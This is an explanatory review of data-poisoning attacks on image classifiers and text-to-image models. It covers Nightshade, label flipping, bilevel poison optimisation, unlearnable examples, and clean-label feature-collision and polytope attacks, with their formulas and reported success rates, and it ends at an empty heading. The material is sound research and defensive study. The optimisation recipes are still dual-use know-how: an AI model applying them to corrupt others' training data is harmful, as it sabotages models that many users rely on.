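# Data poisoning attacks on image recognition and text-to-image training sets

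## What is data poisoning, and what do image models learn from their training data?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters examples or adds new ones so that the trained model malfunctions. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred photographs of dogs labeled "cat" into the pictures a company collects to train an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows. The trained classifier may then label some dogs as cats. If the same photographs end up in the training set of a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, people who ask for a cat may get a dog.

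A poison sample is a training example that someone has altered or added in order to change the trained model. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 poison samples by pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs, and added them to 100,000 ordinary image-caption pairs. They then continued training Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open text-to-image model, on this mixture. When prompted with "dog", the updated model drew cats. With 500 poison samples, the change was faint.

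Data poisoning is older than modern image models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, and they mostly involve text or malware. In the survey's closest example to an image case, a group of extremists uploaded pictures of wheeled ovens tagged as Jewish baby strollers to spoil Google's image search.

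### How a classifier learns

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. A classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), which turns that list into a probability for every class it knows: say 0.95 for "dog", 0.03 for "cat" and 0.02 for everything else. Its makers start with random parameters, feed in pictures that already have labels, and measure how far off the probabilities are. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

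$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $N$ for the number of training images, $x_i$ for image number $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. The probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that label for that image is $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. The sum runs over all images, and dividing by $N$ makes it an average. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. If the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label "dog" for a photograph with that label, the loss for that photograph is about 0.05.

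Training then lowers the cost in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of images, and training takes many thousands of steps.

These formulas work the same way whether or not a label is true. If the same dog photograph is labeled "cat", its loss rises from 0.05 to about 3.5, and it changes the parameters more. For this loss, the push on the network's score for a class equals the difference between the probability the network gave that class and the probability the label specifies. The false label therefore pushes the "dog" score down with a strength of 0.95, whereas the true label would have pushed it up with a strength of 0.05.

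Correctly labelled photographs counteract mislabelled ones. If one dog photograph in ten had the label "cat", and nothing in the pixels set those photographs apart, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.9 for "dog". The classifier outputs the most probable class, so it would still output "dog". Random mislabelling is therefore a weak attack on a classifier, and much of the research in this field has focused on choosing which pictures to alter and how.

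Cinà and colleagues split a classifier into a feature extractor, which converts the picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which assigns the class. Each list is a point in a feature space, where images that the network treats as alike lie close together, and the final layer sets a boundary through that space. In their illustration, the boundary separates stop signs from speed-limit signs, and an attacker places poison samples so that it turns and leaves stop signs on the speed-limit side. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can move a picture a long way in feature space. In one common form of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data), the developer downloads a finished feature extractor and trains only the final layer. The extractor stays fixed, so an attacker with a copy of it can work out in advance where each poison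 sample will lie in feature space.

### How a text-to-image model learns

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) sets out a single training step: pick a picture at random, pick a noise level, mix the picture with random noise at that level, and have the network estimate the noise. The mixture is

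$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise (a random number for every number in the picture), and $t$ is the time step, which sets the noise level. The schedule fixes a value $\bar\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step. Near 1 the picture is almost clean, and near 0 there is hardly anything but noise. At 0.25 the picture enters at half strength and the noise at 0.87.

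*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced the simple squared-error loss that is now standard, for pictures without captions. With the caption added, as in *Dark Miner* (2024), it reads:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

The caption is $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is the estimate that the network with parameters $\theta$ makes from the noisy picture, the time step and the caption. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared errors in each number. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training picture-caption pairs, random noise and time steps. Gradient steps lower this average, as they do for a classifier. To save computing, many systems apply this procedure to a compressed version of the picture in a latent space; *Imagine yourself* (2024) gives the loss in that form.

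To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it estimates, using the user's prompt in place of a caption. Subtracting the noise from a mixture of picture and noise leaves the picture, so estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this equivalence explicit and shows that the best possible estimate is the average of all the noise that could have produced the mixture. With captions, that average is taken over the pictures that go with the caption. When the noise is heavy, little of the picture can be inferred from the mixture, so the estimate depends mainly on the caption. Cat pictures captioned "dog" do their damage at these noise levels, because they are included in the average for "dog".

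A classifier learns how probable each label is for a given picture, while a text-to-image model learns which pictures are probable for a given caption. A dog photograph labeled "cat" therefore pushes a classifier toward labeling dogs as cats, and a generator toward drawing dogs when prompted for a cat. In attacks on generators, the poisoned concept is the word whose pictures the attacker wants to spoil, and the substitute concept is what the model draws instead.

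### What attackers aim for

Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs in general, such as photographs of dogs, cats and road signs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph of a dog, without altering those inputs or changing the model's other answers.

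A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model might label dogs correctly except when a small yellow square appears in the corner of the picture, when it labels them "cat". If the mislabelled training pictures all contain the square and the correctly labelled ones do not, the network can fit both groups at once, because their labels don't conflict over ordinary dog photographs.

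The NIST taxonomy groups the same attacks by the property of the system they damage. Indiscriminate poisoning is an availability breakdown because it makes the model useless to everyone. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are integrity violations because the model keeps working but gives the attacker's answer in selected cases. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data, since someone must later add the trigger to the input.

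NIST's separate list for generative AI also includes targeted and backdoor poisoning, but its examples of poisoned generators are language models, and the categories fit image generators only loosely. The cat pictures of Shan and colleagues affect every prompt that mentions a dog, so the attack reaches far more than a few chosen inputs, though far from all of them, and it uses no secret trigger. They call the attack prompt-specific. The most similar of NIST's attacks on classifiers is probably subpopulation poisoning, which makes a model fail on a whole group of similar inputs.

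### What attackers control and know

In a dirty-label attack, the label or caption does not match the picture. In a clean-label attack, the label looks right to a person, and the attacker has altered only the pixels. This alteration, called a perturbation, is kept under a stated limit so that people hardly notice it. Attackers may need clean-label methods when someone else assigns or checks the labels. NIST lists this restriction as a separate category of attacker capability, "label limit", and gives the example of malware, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poison samples, but they rest on the more realistic assumption that the attacker does not control the labels. On the web, the person who posts a picture often writes its caption too, so an ordinary user can carry out a dirty-label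 attack, though software that compares captions with pictures can catch the mismatch.

Data poisoning in the strict sense requires only control over part of the training data. An attacker who can edit the model's parameters is doing what NIST calls model poisoning, and some published attacks also assume control of the training code. For example, Shan and colleagues point out that several early backdoor attacks on diffusion models assumed the attacker could change the loss or the denoising steps. The attacker in their own work can add a small number of picture-caption pairs and has a copy of an open text-to-image model, but has no access to the training process.

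That copy is a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses to compute poison samples for another model. Attackers need one when they work in a black-box setting, with little or no knowledge of the system under attack. In a white-box setting, they know everything, including the architecture and the training data. This is rarely realistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. Gray-box settings fall in between. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box attackers rely on surrogates and hope that poison computed for one model also works on another. They also noted that some attacks work only if the attacker has the exact test picture in advance, an assumption that earlier work had not stated. These attacks should not be expected to work on another picture of the same thing.

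### Poisoning and adversarial examples

Poison samples are different from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a finished model gets it wrong, which NIST classifies as evasion. For example, an attacker might change a picture of a stop sign until a classifier reads it as a speed limit. The model's parameters stay the same, and it still classifies an unaltered picture of the sign correctly. Poisoning changes the parameters, so the model can fail on unaltered inputs, for all of its users, until somebody repairs or retrains it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two by whether the attack happens during training or when the trained model is used.

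Data poisoning and adversarial attacks use many of the same techniques. An attacker may create both clean-label poison samples and adversarial examples by searching for the small perturbation that moves an image furthest towards another class in feature space. The attacker then adds the poison samples to a training set, or submits the adversarial examples to a model already in use.

### How researchers measure an attack

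Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier gets right. An indiscriminate attack succeeds when it lowers clean accuracy, so the victim can usually detect the attack by routine monitoring, as Vassilev and colleagues observe. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoored classifier, this is the share of pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Image generators need a different test because a prompt has no single correct picture. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of the poisoned concept with each poisoned model and classified them with CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs that scores how well a text fits an image. They counted a picture as a success if CLIP assigned it to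 any other concept on their list. This test counts up to 8% of pictures from unpoisoned models as successes, and it can count a bad picture as a success even if it doesn't show the concept the attacker substituted. They therefore also asked 185 people to rate how well pictures matched the prompt, and these ratings generally gave higher success rates than CLIP did.

The poisoning rate is the number of poison samples as a share of a training set, and it means little until one knows which set. In one experiment Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1,000,000 picture-caption pairs, of which an average of 2,260 related to any one of the concepts they attacked. Add 100 poison samples for one such concept:

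$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.01\%\ \text{of the corpus}, \qquad \frac{100}{2{,}260 + 100} \approx 4.2\%\ \text{of the concept's pictures}$$

The second share is more than 400 times the first, and a poison sample mainly has to outweigh the clean pictures of its own concept. But the advantage shrinks as the corpus grows. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, or about 600,000, and 100 poison samples would make up less than 0.02% of those.

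The poison had a larger effect than even its share of the concept's pictures would suggest. A generator that faithfully reproduced its training data would draw the substitute about as often as the substitute appears under the caption. When Shan and colleagues added 500 plainly mislabelled pairs per concept to the million-pair set, the poison made up about 18% of the concept's pictures, yet the attack success rate was 77% by CLIP and 82% by human rating. They suggest that ordinary pictures of a concept vary so much that their gradient steps partly cancel out, so a smaller group of samples that all move the model in the same direction can have a disproportionate effect.

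## Can bad data make an image classifier worse at everything?

Mislabelled images can do little harm to a classifier even when there are enough of them to change what a generator draws. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a small convolutional network (the standard design for images) still got 91% of test digits right with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy at a ratio of ten to one.

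A classifier can still learn the correct label among many random ones, largely because the correct label remains the most common. With ten classes, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance. At 100 random labels per clean one, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, while each wrong label appears about 10 times. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the gradients from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up, so noise weakens the useful signal without reversing it. More noise therefore requires more clean data. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

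A label flip, which replaces a correct label with a wrong one, does more damage than an added wrong label because it also removes a clean example. Even so, the limit is high. If a share $p$ of the labels in each of $K$ classes flips evenly to the other classes, the correct label keeps a share $1-p$ and each wrong one gets $p/(K-1)$. The correct label stays ahead as long as

$$p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

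which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this limit certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows without bound. With a finite set, the harm starts earlier.

### Flips aimed at one class

Suppose each of ten classes has 1,000 training images and an attacker can flip 600 labels. If the flips are spread evenly, they mislabel 6% of every class and barely affect accuracy. If the attacker instead relabels 600 cats as dogs, 60% of the cats carry the label "dog", and a classifier that fits its data well will call most cats dogs. Using a single wrong label also takes fewer flips, because "dog" becomes as common as "cat" once half the cats are relabeled, while flips spread evenly over all nine wrong labels would have to reach 90% of the cats before those labels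 were as common as "cat". Rolnick and colleagues found the same threshold when they skewed the noise in MNIST towards particular wrong labels. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) fine-tuned the last layers of a classifier for retinal scans. Mislabelling a random part of one disease class, drusen, as healthy significantly lowered the model's accuracy.

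Such an attack ruins accuracy on one class, though, and overall accuracy can hide this. If a class makes up 3% of the test set, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, a bound that *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) sets out for an audio classifier. In its experiment, relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. These results are hard to reconcile, because trucks were about 3% of the data, so the 48 recordings would be only about a sixth of them, and misclassifying nearly all trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by almost 3 points. *Poisoned Acoustics* attributes the missing loss to variation between training runs, and the bound holds whether or not that explanation is right.

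An attacker with more access can also choose which labels to flip by their effect on training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that flipping a carefully selected 5% of the labels can turn the combined gradient away from the direction correct labels would give, and either lower accuracy or make training unstable. This attacker chooses new flips as training proceeds, which someone who only posts pictures on the web cannot do.

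### Why simpler classifiers suffer more

The counting argument assumes a model flexible enough to follow the most common label in each region of the data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested three older kinds of classifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They took 8,000 training images from each set, replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones, and measured the trained classifiers' accuracy on 2,000 clean images.

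| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
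| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

Khan and Abusaqer tested three models, none of them a neural network, with a single random seed, so every figure comes from one draw of images and label flips. Small differences therefore mean little. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the random forest classified ten more test images correctly with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. The gap between the random forest and the other two models is much larger and appears on both datasets. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, so a mislabelled image can shift a boundary used to classify many other images. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and one wrong label probably affects only a few branches.

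An even simpler classifier makes the pull of a bad point easy to calculate. A nearest-mean classifier stores the average position of each class and assigns a new input to the closer average. Put 90 points of class A at 0 on a line, and let class B have its mean at 2. The boundary lies halfway, at 1. Now add ten points at 9 with the label A:

$$\text{mean of A} = \frac{90\times 0 + 10\times 9}{100} = 0.9, \qquad \text{boundary} = \frac{0.9+2}{2} = 1.45$$

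The classifier now labels every B point between 1 and 1.45 as A. Ten points at 2 labelled A, equivalent to ordinary mislabelled examples of B, would have moved the boundary only to 1.1. By choosing where to place the same number of points, the attacker moves the boundary four and a half times as far.

### Choosing the poison by optimisation

For real classifiers, the best placement is much harder to find. Even choosing the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, meaning that no known method solves large cases quickly. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker alter the pixels as well and write the task as a two-level (or bilevel) problem:

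$$\max_{P}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^\star(P)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star(P)\in\arg\min_\theta\, L_{\text{train}\,\cup\,P}(\theta)$$

Here $P$ is the set of poison samples. The victim solves the inner problem, on the right, by training on clean and poisoned data together to find the parameters $\theta^\star(P)$ that minimize the loss. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the $P$ that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on clean validation images, which stand in for the test images the attacker can't see.

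In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this for a classifier whose inner problem is easy to solve. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can, and its solution shifts smoothly as one training point moves, provided the same points keep defining the margin. Biggio and colleagues could therefore calculate which change to a poison image's pixels would raise the validation loss fastest. They copied an image from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then repeatedly moved its pixels a small step in that direction and updated the classifier, until the loss stopped rising.

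They tried it on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, well above the error rate with the plain label flip that started each run. When the classifier had to tell 7s from 1s, the attack gradually straightened the foot of a 7 labelled "1". This is a large effect for 1% poison, but the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later found that the attack grew weaker when they enlarged the training set and kept the poison at 3%.

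With a deep network, solving the inner problem means a complete training run, and the attacker would need a new one after every change to the poison. Calculus offers a shortcut:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \theta^\star}\,\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial P}$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second describes how the trained parameters would shift if a poison pixel changed. Calculating this exactly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and a network may have millions. An attack from 2017 avoided the matrix by tracing the training steps backwards, but when Lu and colleagues ran it against a small convolutional network on the full MNIST dataset, it took 2,153 hours and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

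Lu and colleagues sped this up by training a second network to produce all the poison images together. Their method alternates one step for the attacker with 20 for the victim, and approximates the matrix product it needs without writing out the matrix. It does not change the labels. With poison equal to 3% of the training set, accuracy fell from 99.13% to 98.02% for the convolutional network on MNIST, and from 94.95% to 89.41% for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Simply flipping labels at the same rate lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points. Optimisation therefore made the attack much stronger, but accuracy still fell by less than 6 points, even though the attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure.

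Weak optimisation may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), the same researchers compared poisoning with directly overwriting a network's parameters. A direct change half as large as the parameters reduced the MNIST network's accuracy by almost 25 points. Their earlier poison had moved the parameters further but reduced accuracy by about 1 point. Parameters that greatly reduce accuracy therefore lie close to the good ones, but retraining on the poison did not reach them.

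Training settles where the gradients from all examples cancel. To hold a model at chosen bad parameters, the poison has to balance the pull of the clean data:

$$(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the poison's share of the combined set and each $g$ is an average gradient at those parameters. For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues showed that one poison sample, however extreme, can push back with a strength of at most about 0.28 along the direction that matters. If the clean data pull with a strength of 0.028, the attacker needs at least one poison sample for every ten clean ones, and no cleverer algorithm can get round this. Models trained on squared error have no such ceiling. The nearest-mean classifier has none either, since a single point far enough away can drag a mean anywhere. The proof of the threshold covers linear models, and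 experiments on networks up to ResNets supported the broader idea.

Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it was still unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice. They were sceptical of the attacks with the largest effects, because these require control of most of the training set.

### Unlearnable examples

The people who make a collection of pictures do control every picture in it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that the makers add a perturbation to their pictures before posting them, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a useless model. This perturbation lowers a model's loss, unlike the one in an adversarial example, which raises it. A picture whose loss is already near zero hardly changes the parameters, so the network learns almost nothing from its real content.

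The formula has two minimisations, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one image, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, here 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues train the surrogate for a few steps, adjust the pixels of each image to lower its loss, clip any change larger than $\epsilon$, and repeat until the surrogate makes very few errors on the altered images. They can calculate a separate perturbation for each image or one shared pattern for each class.

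A shared pattern gives the network an easy rule, such as that a faint texture means "bird". Individual perturbations also have a simple structure. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) cites the finding that unlearnable noise is linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to sort the noise by class. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that perturbations made with only linear classifiers as surrogates are effective, and concludes that the noise pushes deep networks towards more linear behaviour and away from useful representations.

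When Huang and colleagues altered all of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 19.93% with individual perturbations and 16.42% with class patterns. Guessing would give 10%. Noise computed on ResNet-18 also worked against other architectures. But the effect almost vanished when part of the data stayed clean:

| Share of CIFAR-10 altered (individual perturbations) | Accuracy, trained on everything | Accuracy, trained on the clean part only |
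|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

This is because a network trained on only the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 already reaches 84% (last column), and adding the altered pictures doesn't lower its accuracy. They raise it slightly, so the network does learn something from them. The method is therefore useless for wrecking a model trained on pictures from the whole web, but it looked more promising as protection for one's own pictures. When Huang and colleagues altered only the birds, the network failed on birds and handled the other classes normally. In a face-recognition test with 50 people whose training photographs were altered and more than 10,000 whose weren't, the model recognised 16% of the clean photographs of those 50, against 86% for everyone else. It could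 still often tell whether two photographs showed the same person from the 50, because it had learned from the unaltered photographs how to compare faces.

The main countermeasure is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer adds the small perturbation that most increases the loss and trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly, so faint patterns are no longer a reliable shortcut. Huang and colleagues found that this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to about 79%, even with slightly stronger noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded by adding a third level of optimisation to find noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's perturbation. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) describes that calculation as requiring a lot of computation and notes that these methods are also limited because they compute noise for the whole image at one fixed resolution.

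Newer schemes improve on the original but have not solved the problem. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to raise the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the data. Under adversarial training, its test network still reached 74.5% accuracy, so it clearly learned from the pictures, although the paper calls such a model largely unusable. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimises changes to colour separately from changes to individual pixels, and reports more resistance to seven defences than 12 earlier schemes showed.

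Pretraining is probably the bigger problem, because so many developers start from an already trained model. A network that already has good features relies less on shortcuts, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that existing unlearnable examples are vulnerable to pretrained models. The paper's alternative, BAIT, ties the perturbations to wrong labels, which is meant to override what the network has already learned. It worked on both pretrained and untrained networks in the paper's tests.

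People who post altered pictures can't update the copies that others have already downloaded, while someone training a model can wait for a better countermeasure. Lu and colleagues cite critics who say, for similar reasons, that unlearnable examples offer "a false sense of security". The tools that artists use against image generators have the same problem.

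## Can correctly labelled images make a classifier misread one chosen picture?

An attacker who controls the labels can make a classifier misread one picture by adding that picture to the training set with the wrong label, which a deep network will usually memorise. The task is harder when someone else assigns the labels honestly. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe, and can make faint changes to a small fraction of the training images. A person checks every training image and labels it correctly, and the trained system does well on its validation images, but it still passes the attacker's bag as safe.

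### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used correctly labelled images to make a classifier misread a chosen picture, with a method called feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a picture of an airplane (the target) as a frog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of a frog (the base) and changes its pixels until the network's features for it closely match those of the airplane picture. The altered photograph still looks like a frog to people, so they label it "frog".

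A network that has not yet trained on the altered frog picture would classify it as an airplane. Training corrects that error by moving the boundary between the classes until the altered frog is on the frog side. The chosen airplane picture lies at almost the same point in feature space. Because it isn't in the training set, training doesn't keep it on the airplane side, and it tends to end up on the frog side too.

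The attacker finds the poison image $p$ by solving

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the features of a picture $x$, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the base. The first term measures how far the picture's features are from the target's, and the second measures how far its pixels have moved from the base. A large $\beta$ keeps the picture looking like a frog but leaves its features further from the airplane's. The algorithm takes a gradient step to lower the first term, then moves every pixel part of the way back towards the base, and repeats.

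Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet (a collection of more than a million labelled photographs). They retrained only its final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. A single poison image, less than 0.06% of the pictures used for retraining, was enough to make the network misclassify the chosen picture. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the other test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack still worked every time when they let no pixel change by more than 2 on the scale of 0 to 255.

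This was close to a best case for the attacker, who had an exact copy of the feature extractor. The final layer also had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture, even outliers. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

### When the features change too

In full fine-tuning, where the developer keeps training all the layers, one poison image no longer works. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with one altered frog image added. The frog and the target airplane overlapped in feature space before this training. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs and the airplane was still among the airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by an average of 23 degrees when the feature extractor was frozen.

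The altered frog exploited flaws in the network's early layers, which made a few changed pixels look like evidence of an airplane. Training on that frog with its correct label repaired the flaws, much as adversarial training does. This defeats the attack, because a network that learns to classify the frog correctly also learns to tell it apart from the target.

To keep the target and the poison images together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 poison images made from different bases. These made up 0.1% of CIFAR-10. The network then had to find features that separated the target from all 50 at once, but this small network often failed and instead placed the target among the poison images. The attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It made the network classify an airplane as a frog in 53% of trials,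 or 70% when the attackers picked the airplanes that the network was least sure about. They set no fixed limit on how much they altered the poison images, and the outline of the airplane is visible in some of them.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the feature extractor, since two pictures that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore placed several poison images around the target in feature space instead of on top of it. Their attack is called Convex Polytope, after the shape whose corners are the poison images.

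If a linear final layer assigns every corner to one class, it must assign everything between the corners to that class too. Let $m(z)$ be the lead of the attacker's class over some other class at the point $z$. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of the poison images $p_j$, with weights $c_j$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Since the scores are linear,

$$m\big(\phi(t)\big) = m\Big(\sum_j c_j\,\phi(p_j)\Big) = \sum_j c_j\, m\big(\phi(p_j)\big) > 0$$

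The lead at the target is an average of the leads at the corners, so it is positive if all of those are. The target can also shift somewhat from one network to another and still be inside the shape.

To build such a shape, Zhu and colleagues minimise the distance between the target and a weighted average of the poison images, summed over $m$ surrogate models:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_{ij}\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(t)-\sum_j c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2}\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert p_j-b_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

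The weights can differ between surrogates, and the denominator stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum.

The Convex Polytope attack was tested on networks trained on most of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on 500 other pictures from it. Five of the 500 (1%) were poisoned pictures of ships, and the target was a picture of a frog. Each pixel value could change by up to 25.5 out of 255, about three times the limit in later work. When the feature extractor was frozen, Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most networks, while feature collision with the same 18 surrogates never passed 50%. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the attack again almost always failed if the poison images surrounded the target only in the final feature space. Surrounding it at several layers raised the success rate above 60% for architectures that were among the surrogates, but the rate stayed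 very low for GoogLeNet, whose design differs more.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that nothing in Convex Polytope moves the target further in once it is just inside the shape. The target therefore tends to end up near an edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* sets all $k$ weights to $1/k$, which draws the target to the centre. With the same five ships and the same limit, a version of this attack that averages over random variants of each surrogate raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points for frozen extractors and 27 points for full fine-tuning. The attack is also much faster because it doesn't have to search for weights. Against frozen extractors, the basic version took 47 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours for Convex Polytope.

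Adding poison images helped more than strengthening the perturbations. In shorter runs by Aghakhani and colleagues, the success rate rose from 28% with three images to 58% with ten. With five images, raising the perturbation limit from about 2.5 to about 8 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 33%. It reached 40% at a limit of about 13, then levelled off. Knowledge of the victim's data also mattered, as the success rate was only 20–25% when the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor had trained on entirely different pictures.

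### Looking ahead in training

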